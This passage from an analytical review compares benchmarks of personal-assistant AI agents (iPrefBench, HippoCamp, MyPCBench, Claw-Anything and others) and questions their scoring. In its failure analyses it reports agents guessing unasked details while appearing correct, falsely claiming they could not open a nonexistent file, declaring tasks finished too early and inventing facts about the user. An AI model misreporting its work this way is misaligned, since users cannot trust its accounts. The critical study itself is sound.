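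The richer condition was also supposed to let agents open an app by name, without finding its icon, but this action can't explain Opus's improvement. Jang and colleagues report in their tables that the Claude and OpenAI models didn't have it. Gemini did, and used it for 18% of its actions, yet its overall score rose by less than a point. They nevertheless credit the action with removing an obstacle in about 70% of the 26 tasks that Opus failed with screenshots and passed with the tree. Opus's improvement most likely came from the labels and exact positions. Knowing exactly where each icon is would also prevent many failures on the home screen.

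The step limit affects the comparison too. On memory tasks, Opus used an average of 49.4 of its 50 steps with screenshots, so it must have run out of steps in nearly every run. With the tree it averaged 39.3 steps, and the share of memory tasks it had solved rose from 17% by step 30 to 54% by step 50. A limit of 30 steps would have made the headline result much less impressive, and a limit of 100 might have made the screenshot score much higher.

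The falls among the weaker models are less certain than the rises. Gemini fell only from 10 memory tasks to 8. GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 35 tasks to 21 overall, and Jang and colleagues suggest that the roughly 3,100 extra tokens of text at each step overwhelmed it. But in their check for judge bias, the same model rose from 15.6% to 33.6% with the tree, on 128 runs in each condition. They describe these runs as a subset, but 33.6% of 128 is 43 successes, more than twice the 21 that the main table reports for all 133 tasks. The two results can't describe the same runs, and the paper doesn't reconcile them.

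Another experiment kept the screenshots but gave Qwen3.5 commands for each app, such as one that logs a meal directly, so it no longer had to tap through menus. It solved 24.8% of the tasks, up from 12.8%. Much of iOSWorld's difficulty for these models thus came from operating the phone. The researchers also got the tree through an Apple tool for software developers, which an ordinary phone assistant couldn't use. They regard the screenshot scores as the better guide to what an assistant could do in practice.

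### iPrefBench: what to infer and what to ask

Ning and colleagues, at Ohio State University and Apple, used the same simulated phone but removed most of the searching. Their agent starts with a log of 3,051 dated entries that describe Jordan's purchases, messages, workouts and other activity in plain English. It sees screenshots but not the tree, and it can ask the user questions. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user, with instructions to answer only what the agent asks.

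Earlier tests usually provided either a user history, which can make some questions unnecessary, or a simulated user to ask, but not both. A few provided both but didn't record which source held each missing detail. iPrefBench labels every missing detail as either inferable from the history or ask-only. In "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the restaurant is inferable, while the time and the number of people are ask-only.

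Coding agents drafted 188 tasks. Eight reviewers revised them, two more people tried them on the simulator, and 130 remained. Of these, 76 have at least one ask-only detail. Where the log was ambiguous, the reviewers edited the records until they supported a clear preference, so they would have edited the records behind a request like the Friday dinner. Where they could, they also chose ask-only values that differed from the app's default, so that an agent would seldom succeed by leaving a form unchanged.

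The scoring separates required actions from personal details. For example, making a restaurant booking is a required action, and choosing the restaurant this user wants is a personal detail. A task counts as a success only if the agent meets every criterion, and tasks have about five criteria on average. An LLM judge, again Sonnet 5, agreed with human graders on 95.7% of the criteria they checked. All figures in the table are percentages.

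| Model | Whole task right | Required actions done | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 |
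| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 |

These models are newer than the ones in the iOSWorld experiment, and they operated the phone much better. Using screenshots alone, they averaged 21 to 26 of the 50 steps allowed. The results suggest that by October 2026, operating this phone was no longer the main difficulty. They are not new iOSWorld scores, because the tasks are different and the log replaces a lot of exploring.

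Ning and colleagues read all 79 of Sonnet 5's failed tasks and found at least one mistake about a personal detail in 89% of them. Sometimes the agent never noticed that there was anything to decide. Asked to book a trip for "a few days coming up", one agent accepted the dates that the flight app had already filled in. In other cases, the agent noticed that information was missing and guessed. An agent ordering a car for the user and some friends assumed there were at most four people, but there were five.

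Kimi K3 got some ask-only details right without asking about them. It asked about only 15.9% of these details, or about 18. Even if each of those was the only such detail in its task, the answers could account for full scores on at most 18 of the 76 tasks, for an average of 24%. Its actual average for ask-only details was 39.3%. The rest probably came from guesses or default values that happened to be right. A user who saw a correct booking would not know that the agent had made up the time.

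The agents already had instructions to ask when they couldn't settle an important detail. Adding a separate stage before the task helped much more. In this stage, the model listed the open details and wrote a question for each one it couldn't answer from the log. Sonnet 5 then asked questions about 85.0% of the ask-only details, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, higher than Opus 5's rate without the extra stage. The low scores in the table therefore partly reflect how the agents were set up, not only what the models can do.

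The extra stage also produced more unnecessary questions. The paper reports that Sonnet 5 went from about one unnecessary question in every seven tasks to about one per task, counting any question the log could have answered. Some users would find that tiresome, but others would want an agent to check before it spends their money, even when it is probably right.

Ning and colleagues also varied how much of the log the agent received. With no history, Qwen3.8-27B got about 35% of the inferable details right, presumably because many habits are common. With the 50 entries most relevant to the request, it got 63% right, and the full log brought no further improvement. But as the history grew, the agent became less likely to ask about the ask-only details, which Jordan's past couldn't settle. The share it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

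## What happens when agents search a person's files?

iPrefBench gave agents their user's history written out in plain English. HippoCamp gives agents the files themselves, including contracts, lecture slides, photos, voice memos and video. Yang and colleagues built three users' computers for it, with over 2,000 files in 27 formats, and collected 581 questions about the files. The agents only answer questions and never book or buy anything, so they can't fail by missing a small button.

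### The files and the questions

The three users are fictional, but most of each user's files come from several real people. Bei Weiwei is a graduate student who tutors and makes videos, Adam Turner works in law, and Victoria Anne Clarke is a senior financial analyst. Two thirds of Bei's files are images, video or audio, and her videos take up about 35.6 GB of the benchmark's 42.4 GB. About 80% of Adam's files and 84% of Victoria's are documents. Most of the files date from 2024 and 2025, but a few go back to 2012.

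Yang and colleagues divide the questions into two kinds. Factual retention questions are about something that the files state or show. In one, the agent has to identify which of Bei's photos meets the requirements for a Japanese visa. It must find the official rules in a PDF, which call for a 45-millimetre square photo with a white background, and then look through her pictures for one that complies. Despite its name, the category also includes drafting a reply to a client's email with support from a legal precedent.

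Profiling questions cover the user's habits, preferences, plans or past. One is about how the user copes with stress when work and exams pile up. The reference answer is a morning run on most days but not on Wednesdays. No single file contains the whole pattern. The runs are in a half-marathon training plan and running logs, the legal-aid work that takes up Wednesdays is in chat messages, and the tense feeling after a missed run is in diary entries.

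In another profiling question, the agent must plan the afternoon of 14 November 2025, when a networking event clashes with a child's dental appointment. The right answer depends on how the user settled earlier clashes. The user put work first only if the family commitment could be rescheduled and someone else could help.

The published percentages imply 521 factual questions and 60 profiling questions (20 per user), so one answer changes a user's profiling score by five percentage points.

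For each question, annotators recorded a reference answer, the smallest set of files that supports it, and the page or timestamp where the evidence appears. One file is enough for 354 of the 581 questions. At the other extreme, "How long was my last stay in Japan?" has 111 supporting files.

### Retrieval F1 and answer accuracy

HippoCamp scores an agent's answer and the files it found separately. Answer accuracy is the share of answers that an LLM judge, GPT-4o, marks as correct. The judge compares each answer with the reference, allows different wording and harmless extra detail, and penalises missing key information. Yang and colleagues had people audit a sample of the judge's decisions but don't report how often the auditors agreed with it.

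This kind of marking suits the visa photo better than some of the open questions. In one, Victoria is thinking of taking up the guitar and asks how to start. An agent could give her good advice that doesn't match the reference.

Retrieval F1 compares the files an agent retrieved or cited, R, with the annotators' smallest sufficient set, G. It combines two simpler measures:

- Precision is the share of the agent's files that belong to the annotated set: P = |G ∩ R| ÷ |R|.
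- Recall is the share of the annotated set that the agent found: Rec = |G ∩ R| ÷ |G|.
- F1 = 2 × P × Rec ÷ (P + Rec).

Suppose a question has six supporting files, and an agent returns ten files that include three of them. Its precision is 3/10, its recall is 3/6, and its F1 is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. A second agent reads all six files and answers correctly but cites only one, so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/6, and its F1 is about 0.29. A third agent returns all six along with 54 irrelevant files, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.1, and its F1 is about 0.18.

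The agent with the best F1 here found half of the evidence, while the other two found all of it. A low F1 can therefore mean that an agent missed the relevant files, included too many others with them, or found them but didn't cite them.

### What nine systems scored

Standard RAG fetches passages once and then answers. Self-RAG also grades the passages and can search again if they look irrelevant. ReAct (2022) has a model alternate between reasoning and searching. Search-R1 is a model trained to search while it reasons. The three terminal agents run commands to list files and open them as text or images. ChatGPT Agent Mode, OpenAI's commercial product, searched the files through its own interface.

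All figures in the table are percentages.

| System | Profiling accuracy | Factual accuracy | Profiling F1 | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent Mode | 48.3 | 62.8 | 21.0 | 35.3 |
| Terminal agent, GPT-5.2 | 30.0 | 48.2 | 11.1 | 24.6 |
| Standard RAG | 26.7 | 30.2 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| Terminal agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 23.3 | 15.0 | 26.4 |
| ReAct, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0 | 38.7 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
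| Terminal agent, Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 17.3 |
| ReAct, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.5 | 28.5 | 11.8 | 43.1 |
| Self-RAG | 10.0 | 27.5 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Search-R1 | 5.0 | 25.3 | 10.8 | 41.0 |

ChatGPT Agent Mode got 29 of the 60 profiling questions right. Its factual score was 90.3% on Adam's files, 67.0% on Victoria's and 31.2% on Bei's. The 62.8% in the table is the average of those three scores. Counting every question equally gives a lower score, 56.8%, because the benchmark has about twice as many factual questions about Bei as about Adam.

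Search-R1 scored 25.3% on factual questions but only 5.0% on profiling, or three correct answers out of 60. Yang and colleagues write that profiling accuracy is lower for every method, but the terminal agents using Qwen and Gemini did slightly better on profiling than on factual questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with both a search tool and terminal commands, which gives a rough idea of how much the tools matter. On factual questions, it scored 38.7% with the search tool and 23.3% with the commands. On profiling, it did better with the commands, but only by three questions. GPT-5.2 scored 48.2% on factual questions with the same commands, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the tools.

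ChatGPT Agent Mode listed folders, read likely files and changed direction when a guess was wrong. Yang and colleagues credit this approach for its lead. They may be right, but the product also differs from the other systems in its model and tools, and no experiment tests these factors separately. It averaged about 13 minutes per question, compared with about five seconds for standard RAG.

A score of 48.3% is hard to judge without a human score to compare it with. Yang and colleagues describe the systems as far below human performance, but neither their paper nor the project page gives a human score. Many of the questions came from contributors who knew their own files. A stranger given Bei's laptop might also struggle to work out how long she spent in Japan. In LiveBrowseComp, people failed most of the questions, even though every question has a documented answer.

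These systems are also out of date. The newest model in the table, GPT-5.2, is from December 2025, and developers have since replaced it and the others with stronger ones. The project page's leaderboard lists only the original nine systems. *FileGram* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reused some of HippoCamp's files to test whether memory systems could infer simulated users' working habits. Existing systems reached at most 48–50%, but that test also relied on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it can't show how current models would do.

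### Right answers without the right files

On factual questions, GPT-5.2 in the terminal had an accuracy of 48.2% and an F1 of 24.6%. Yang and colleagues interpret gaps like this as a sign that the model answered from parametric knowledge instead of the user's files. But their precision and recall figures suggest that F1 was low because the agent returned many extra files. It found 47.6% of the supporting files for these questions, close to its accuracy of 45.7% when every question counts equally. Its precision was 18.0%, so most of the files it returned weren't in the annotated set. An agent that opens five files to find the one it needs has an F1 of 0.33 on that question even if its answer is perfect.

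ChatGPT Agent Mode answered 56.8% of the factual questions correctly, but its average recall was 30.3%. With that average, at most 30.3% of the questions could have had perfect recall, so it answered at least 26.5% of all the factual questions correctly without returning the full annotated set.

Some of those answers might come from the model's own knowledge. But the product often left file references out of its output, so it may have read files that it never cited. Some facts also appear in several places. If the annotators chose a calendar entry and the agent found the same date in an email, the answer is correct but recall for the calendar entry is zero.

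A model could more plausibly answer some questions from parametric knowledge than others. It can't have learned from public data which of Bei's photos has a white background. But one of Victoria's questions asks what drove Walmart's revenue growth over four quarters, and Walmart publishes its results. Another asks how Apple's share buybacks might change if its cash balance fell or interest rates shifted. HippoCamp's rules require the files to support every answer, but a model could still have learned an answer in training.

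Asking the same questions without the files, as Ryan and colleagues did for the Enron emails, would show which ones models can answer from parametric knowledge. Yang and colleagues report no such baseline. *AGORA* (2026) introduces a benchmark of workplace documents, with questions intended to require a fixed collection of documents and to be unanswerable from parametric knowledge. Researchers could run HippoCamp's existing questions without any files, then drop or separately report those that models still answer.

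### The breakdown by capability

Yang and colleagues also label each question with the capabilities it needs: search, perception and reasoning. Perception means getting usable evidence out of a file, such as by reading a slide or finding the right moment in a video. They conclude that perception is the most widespread bottleneck, because every system's perception score on profiling questions is low. They report that ChatGPT Agent Mode scored 56.5% for search, 28.5% for perception and 55.8% for reasoning.

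Those figures probably belong to the factual questions, because the table that contains them appears to have its profiling and factual halves swapped. Here are three systems' overall scores in the main results and in the capability table, written as F1/accuracy.

| System | Main results, profiling | Main results, factual | Capability table, "profiling" | Capability table, "factual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
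| Search-R1 | 10.8 / 5.0 | 41.0 / 25.3 | 34.2 / 22.1 | 10.1 / 5.0 |
| ReAct, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8 / 13.5 | 43.1 / 28.5 | 33.5 / 22.2 | 11.7 / 14.2 |
| Self-RAG | 15.2 / 10.0 | 31.9 / 27.5 | 26.2 / 19.6 | 14.1 / 9.4 |

The capability table averages the questions differently, so its numbers shouldn't match the main results exactly. But for all nine systems, its "factual" columns come within 1.5 points of the main profiling F1 and 3.5 points of the main profiling accuracy. Another table in the paper's appendix agrees with the main results. The project page repeats the capability table's labels, so settling the matter would take a correction from the researchers or a fresh calculation from their data.

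If the halves are swapped, the conclusion changes. Perception is then the weakest capability on factual questions for all nine systems. On profiling questions, perception is the strongest for eight of the nine, and reasoning is the weakest for seven. ChatGPT Agent Mode's profiling scores become 49.1% for search, 55.5% for perception and 33.8% for reasoning. The profiling results would fit the questions, since working out a habit from many records takes more than reading each one correctly.

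Even with the right labels, these scores don't show which step an agent got wrong. The perception score is the agent's accuracy on questions that need some kind of perception. An agent that watches a video correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion loses a point for both perception and reasoning. The score also gives each subtype of perception equal weight, so a handful of video questions can count as much as hundreds about documents.

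The swap also affects a second conclusion, that agents usually find the relevant files and go wrong afterwards. The evidence for this is good on factual questions, where standard RAG retrieved 75.0% of the supporting files but answered only 27.6% of the questions correctly. Finding the right file wasn't enough, though RAG may have fetched the wrong passage from it.

Yang and colleagues support the same conclusion for profiling with high retrieval scores for ReAct with Qwen and for Search-R1, but those scores come from the doubtful half of the table. In the main results, both systems have a profiling F1 below 12%, and ChatGPT Agent Mode has both the best F1 and the best accuracy. No system returned more than about a fifth of the supporting files for profiling questions. Some systems may have read files without citing them, but the results don't rule out poor searching as a major cause of failure.

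### "What do I usually do each week for my health?"

Yang and colleagues follow this question through four systems. The answer is spread over calendar events, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails.

Standard RAG retrieved Walmart's 2017 annual report and other financial documents, then reported that the files held no relevant evidence. It probably retrieved them because company disclosures contain the word "health". A running log may contain only dates and distances, without that word, just as the receipts behind the "usual Friday dinner" may not contain that phrase.

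Search-R1 gave general health advice even though the computer held relevant files. Yang and colleagues call this grounding avoidance, where an agent finds evidence but doesn't commit to an answer based on it. They suggest that the model falls back on safe, general replies when the files are unlike its training data. Their statistical support is the gap between a profiling F1 of 34.2% and an accuracy of 5.0%, but the 34.2% comes from the apparently mislabelled columns. The main results give an F1 of 10.8%, and Search-R1 returned only 7.6% of the supporting files on profiling questions. In most cases, it probably gave general advice because it hadn't found the evidence.

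The terminal agent using GPT-5.2 said it couldn't open a file called `Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt`, which didn't exist. This is worse than admitting failure, because the user might go looking for the journal or conclude that it was damaged. It is also one of the easiest errors to catch, since the agent had a command for listing files, and a few lines of code could compare every file name in an answer with the names on the disk.

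ChatGPT Agent Mode came closest. It found real health records, but it attributed the routine in them to the user's pet.

### Whose records are they?

The agent found the right kind of evidence, real health records on the right computer, but it was wrong about whose health they described. Yang and colleagues call this error entity misattribution.

An agent searching a personal computer can easily mistake someone else's information for the owner's, or overlook information that is the owner's. In an invented example, an analyst's calendar might contain "dentist, 3 pm", meaning her son's appointment, and "tablets with breakfast", meaning the cat's tablets. She knows this and has no reason to write it down. The vet's invoice names her as the customer, although the cat was the patient. "I" in a saved message means whoever wrote it, who may be a friend, whereas "I" in a request to the agent means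 the owner. An agent that searches for the owner's name could therefore find the vet's bill and miss her own running log, which doesn't contain her name.

Mistakes like this can do more harm than a failed search, which leaves the user no worse off if the assistant reports that it found nothing. When an assistant books a check-up around someone else's medication schedule, it gives the user no sign that anything is wrong.

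Yang and colleagues recommend that agents keep an explicit record of the people and animals in the files and update it as they read. They also use confusion about who is who to explain the gap between Bei and Adam. In their view, Adam's legal files have formal documents and clear roles, while Bei's mix friends, pets and social life. They think these differences matter more than the subject of the files.

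The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment can't separate it from the others. Bei's computer also has far more images and video, and her questions are different from Adam's. File format alone doesn't explain the differences in scores, since documents make up a slightly larger share of Victoria's files than of Adam's, yet ChatGPT Agent Mode scored 23 points lower on her factual questions than on his. All nine systems did best on Adam's factual questions, but the order of difficulty after that varies between systems. Self-RAG, for example, scored 26.1% on Bei's and 17.7% on Victoria's.

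A direct test would keep Bei's files and questions the same but add the owner's name to every record where it is unclear. If agents then did much better, confusion about people would be a large part of the problem. Yang and colleagues don't report how often agents made this kind of mistake, so the pet is a telling example but doesn't establish how common the mistake is.

### Checking the answer before giving it

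None of the nine systems had a separate final step for checking its answer against the files. Yang and colleagues propose adding one, in which the agent links each claim to a specific place in a file and looks for contradictions, but they didn't test it. The nearest evidence is the extra stage that helped Claude Sonnet 5 on iPrefBench, though that stage decided what to ask the user and didn't verify anything.

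A final check would probably help more with some of the health answers than with others. It would immediately expose the invented journal and show that no file supported Search-R1's advice. Standard RAG's answer is harder to check, because confirming that no evidence exists requires searching again in a different way.

The answer about the pet could pass the check, because every claim in it might link to a real file, with the right dates and no contradictions. The check would catch the error only if it also required evidence of who each record is about.

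## What happens when the evidence is spread across apps and accounts?

The health records in HippoCamp came in many formats, but all were files on one computer. Much of the evidence about a real person is in separate accounts with a bank, an airline, a mail provider and a messaging company, and none of these companies has the others' records. An agent that can open every account still has to work out which records belong together.

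### One dinner, five records

In MyPCBench, Michael Scott takes Holly to dinner at Cooper's Seafood House at 7:30 on 28 March 2026. Jang and colleagues wrote the dinner as a single entry in the file that defines Michael's life. Their software then added traces of it to his computer: a restaurant reservation, a bank charge, a calendar block, a message asking his colleague Jim what to wear, and a few anxious web searches.

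*ASTRA-bench* (Xiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls every digital record "a lossy projection of an event", meaning that it keeps some facts about the event and drops others, which nobody can recover from that record alone. The bank charge has the price of the dinner but not Holly's name, which appears in the message to Jim without the price. The calendar shows that Michael planned to go, but not that he went.

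Suppose Michael asks what the dinner with Holly cost. Searching for "Holly" brings up a message that includes the restaurant and date but not the amount, so the agent has to use those details to find the payment in his bank account. Joining two tables in a company's database is easy when both contain the same order number. Records from different companies seldom share a number, so the agent has to match them by date, place, person and amount. Any of these can mislead it. A card payment may post two days late, or under the name of the restaurant's parent company. If Holly later paid back half, the true cost depends on a second transaction that doesn't mention dinner.

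An agent that misses one page containing a public fact can find the fact on another page, but when an answer needs three partial records from different apps or accounts, the agent fails if it misses any of them. If it has a 30% chance of missing each record, independently of the others, it finds all three only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

### Three ways a request can be complex

Xiu and colleagues, at Apple, simulated events in the lives of five people and then generated the records that each event would leave in their contacts, calendar, email, text messages, WhatsApp and call log. Human authors wrote 2,413 scenarios about these records, and an agent has 27 tools for searching and changing them. Annotators rated each scenario as low, moderate or high on three axes:

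- Referential complexity is the difficulty of working out whom or what the user means. "Email John Appleseed" is low. "Text the person who emailed me last night" is high, because the agent must find the email, identify the sender and look up a phone number.
- Informational complexity is the amount of evidence the agent has to find and combine. Setting an alarm for 6 a.m. is low, but setting one for the user's usual time is high.
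- Functional complexity concerns the actions and how they depend on each other. Sending John a message is low. Checking whether the user is free at three tomorrow and, if so, scheduling a call with Sarah is high.

An LLM judge rated how fully each agent completed the task. The table gives average ratings out of 100 for four of the eight models, at low and then high complexity.

| Model | Referential | Informational | Functional |
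|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.2 → 86.8 | 94.6 → 88.3 | 91.8 → 87.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.2 → 85.1 | 95.4 → 86.3 | 92.2 → 84.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.7 → 65.6 | 90.6 → 68.7 | 78.6 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 82.3 → 48.3 | 85.7 → 48.1 | 66.6 → 52.9 |

The sharp decline with complexity that Xiu and colleagues describe appears in the two weaker models here, but Opus lost only four to seven points on each axis. The functional results don't decline steadily, since six of the eight models did better on tasks with two or three dependent steps than on tasks with one.

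The axes also overlap more than the paper's term "orthogonal" suggests. By its counts, 91 of the 170 scenarios with high functional complexity (54%) also have high referential complexity, compared with about 12% of all scenarios. Some of the drop on the functional axis may therefore come from phrases like "the person who emailed me" rather than from the number of actions.

Every model was better at finding the right records than at filling in the details of an action, such as the time and guests of a calendar event. Opus scored 93.4 on finding records and 84.8 on filling in details. But there wasn't much to search. The five people have 622 records between them, covering an average of 14 days each. By comparison, Michael Scott has 2,398 emails alone. The tools also include commands that return every email or every message at once.

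### MyPCBench: one user and 17 apps

To write tasks for MyPCBench, Jang and colleagues filtered 2,749 requests from the OpenClaw forum and rewrote the ones they kept to fit Michael's records. The benchmark has 184 tasks on a desktop with 17 web apps, and 68% of the tasks need more than one app. In one task, Michael has booked trips to Jamaica and Barbados about four weeks apart and wants to know whether his credit card can cover both.

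Each task has 3 to 13 criteria, and an LLM judge checks them one at a time against screenshots of the whole run. An agent fully solves a task only if it meets every criterion. The rubric score gives partial credit for the criteria it meets. Figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Tasks fully solved | Rubric score, all tasks | Rubric score, one app | Rubric score, seven or more apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
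| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4 | 81.8 | 87.4 | 67.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1 | 65.4 | 69.9 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3 | 54.1 | 67.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0 | 48.8 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7 | 7.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |

Opus fully solved 66% of the single-app tasks but only 36% (8 of 22) of those with seven or more apps. Some of this drop may be because tasks with more apps probably have more criteria, all of which an agent must meet to fully solve the task. An agent that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently, will fully solve 86% of tasks with 3 criteria but only 51% of tasks with 13. Extra criteria don't lower the rubric score in this way, yet it also fell by nearly 20 points, so the tasks with many apps really are harder.

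The researchers sorted the judge's explanations for failed criteria into five types. These are the totals for all six models:

- The agent declared the task finished too early (354).
- It never opened an app that the task required (323).
- It gave up at an obstacle such as a slow page or a pop-up window (129).
- It started a document but didn't save or export it (47).
- It made up a fact about Michael instead of reading it from his records (31).

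The first two types account for 77% of the total, and they often occur together, because an agent that treats the task as finished won't open the remaining apps. In one run, an agent visited nine apps but never opened the restaurant app to make the reservation the task required, even though every agent's instructions listed and briefly described all 17 apps. Invented facts accounted for under 4%. Jang and colleagues warn that these counts come from a single judge and show the pattern of failures, not their exact frequency.

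Some failures have little to do with whether the agent found the right information. The agents could run commands as well as use the screen. In one task, a Claude model read a project board's data by sending commands straight to the app, and the judge failed it because it never opened the projects on screen, though a user who only wanted the information might not care how the model got it.

### Claw-Anything: months of activity

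*Claw-Anything* (2026) includes more material. Its 200 tasks come with over three months of simulated activity and involve an average of 10.1 services, such as mail, calendar, finance and notes. Written out as text, the records and logs for a task average 191,700 words, while the six comparable benchmarks in the paper have between 1,700 and 12,100. In 50 of the tasks, the agent must also operate a simulated phone.

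Each model tried every task three times. Pass@1 is the success rate averaged over the three tries. Pass^3 is the share of tasks the model solved on all three tries, which matters if you want to hand over a job without checking it. Pass@3 is the share it solved at least once.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass^3 (%) | Pass@3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.5 | 20.0 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.8 | 13.5 | 48.0 |
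| GLM-5.1 | 31.7 | 17.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8 | 2.0 | 19.0 |

GPT-5.5 solved 20.0% of the tasks in all three tries and 53.5% at least once. If it had the same 34.5% chance on every task and each try were independent, those figures would be about 4% and 72%. Its success therefore depended heavily on the task. It solved 40 tasks every time and 93 not at all. It solved the other 67 once or twice, so a user's result on those would have depended on luck.

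Scores were low partly because some tasks used the phone. GPT-5.5 solved 40.2% of the tasks that used only text commands, but 17.3% of those that also used the phone. Opus 4.7 solved 40.0% and 7.3%, respectively.

### Longer histories, noise and conflicting records

*Claw-Anything* also reports that success fell as the simulated user's history grew longer and as tasks involved more services. It fell steadily, too, as the researchers added irrelevant events, such as an email the user drafted and discarded or a note they wrote and deleted. The agent can't tell in advance that these events don't matter.

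Conflicting records made agents much less likely to succeed. In one type of task, the calendar and other official sources show that everything is going to plan, but a chat message shows that it isn't. An agent that reads only the calendar finds a clear answer and has no obvious reason to keep looking. This sort of conflict is common because records are lossy. A calendar entry, for example, records what someone intended when they wrote it.

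Conflicting information hurts some models more than others. On the 37 ASTRA-bench scenarios with false or contradictory information, GPT-4.1 scored 58 out of 100 for task completion, compared with 81 on the rest. Opus 4.5 scored 89 on those scenarios and 92 on the rest. With only 37 scenarios, Opus's three-point gap could easily be chance.

Agents succeeded on 6.7% of the tasks that test unprompted help, compared with 25.9% of requested tasks. In the unprompted tasks, the agent checks the user's accounts at intervals and has to find something worth raising. Without a request that specifies what to look for and when the task is done, it has to pick a single problem out of months of ordinary activity. These tasks are also harder to grade because someone has to decide beforehand what the agent should find, so an agent that makes a different but useful suggestion may fail.

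Another experiment removed the activity logs, and success on tasks that depend on them dropped from 21.0% to zero. Removing the tools for tasks that span several services also cut success on those tasks, from 24.0% to zero. *Claw-Anything* presents the first result as support for giving agents access to more of a user's data, but both results follow from the choice of tasks, which can't be solved without the missing logs or tools. The zeros are still useful as a no-context baseline because they show that the agents weren't guessing the answers.

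In the full setting, agents most often failed because they found the relevant information but didn't carry out the right action. Xiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with two weeks of records. Made-up facts were fairly rare, as in MyPCBench.

### Newer models

MyPCBench scores have risen quickly since June. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team and the XLANG Lab report that Claude Opus 4.8 fully solved 62.0% of the tasks, while their own model solved 58.7%. These agents used only the screen, mouse and keyboard.

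*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a rubric score above 90% by September. The comparable figure for Opus 4.6 is its rubric score of 81.8%, not the 55.4% of tasks it fully solved. The new result covers only 38 of the 184 tasks, which the researchers chose because scores on them closely track scores on the full set. Three of the four people who built MyPCBench co-wrote the paper, and they now call for harder tasks.

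Scores for the older models have also changed. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking from 15 July, lists GPT-5.5 as fully solving 45.1% of tasks, up from 29.3% in the original paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 39.1% to 50.5%, and Opus 4.6 from 55.4% to 58.2%. The average number of steps for the two Claude models is unchanged, which suggests that the benchmark's makers regraded the same runs rather than repeating them. If so, the change in grading alone raised Sonnet's score by about 11 points. The breakdown by number of apps comes from the earlier grading, so its exact percentages may no longer hold.

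### Is it the personal data or the length?

Jang and colleagues write that failures cluster on long tasks with many apps, "where personalization stresses an assistant the most." But such tasks would be hard even if they involved no personal context. An agent that forgets the ninth step of a task will forget it whether it is planning Michael's holiday or preparing a company's stock report.

The paper's results give some support to this objection. Eleven of the tasks require profiling, such as working out what Michael usually tips on food deliveries. These are arguably the most personal tasks in the set, yet Opus 4.6 fully solved 82% of them, compared with 55.4% overall. GPT-5.5 also did better on them, with 45% compared with 29.3% overall. The paper's conclusion lists habit inference among the hardest categories, but its table of rubric scores ranks it second easiest of six.

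With only eleven tasks, though, Opus's nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 98%. The tipping question may also be easier than questions about other habits, because all the evidence is in one delivery app and the agent only has to calculate an average. HippoCamp's profiling questions, where the evidence was spread across many kinds of file, were much harder for the agents that attempted them.

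The objection fits less well with the thirteen tasks that require only one fact from Michael's records, such as his air miles balance. If length were the whole explanation, these should have been among the easiest, but Opus fully solved only 54% of them. With so few tasks, this could also be chance.

*Qwen-CUA* reports the percentage of tasks that three models fully solved on MyPCBench and OSWorld 2.0, along with their scores on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original OSWorld. According to Epoch AI, OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

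| Model | OSWorld-Verified | MyPCBench | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4 | 62.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-CUA | 86.2 | 58.7 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 47.3 | 13.9 |

All three models scored lower on Michael's computer than on the original OSWorld tasks, but far higher than on the long ones. In results from Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra also scored higher on MyPCBench (over 90% with partial credit) than on OSWorld 2.0 (75% to 77% at its two highest reasoning settings). A benchmark can therefore be much harder than MyPCBench without being built around one person's history.

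This doesn't prove that length is the cause, because the benchmarks also differ in software, grading and how much they require of the agent. Astra also scored above 90% on CUA-World, another benchmark of long tasks, so long tasks aren't always hard for it.

*Claw-Anything* provides evidence that some of the difficulty comes from the tools. Its agents normally either received full instructions for every tool at the start or saw short descriptions and had to look up the instructions they needed. With the short descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 43.0% to 26.7% and GLM-5 from 29.3% to 14.0%, even though the user's data was the same.

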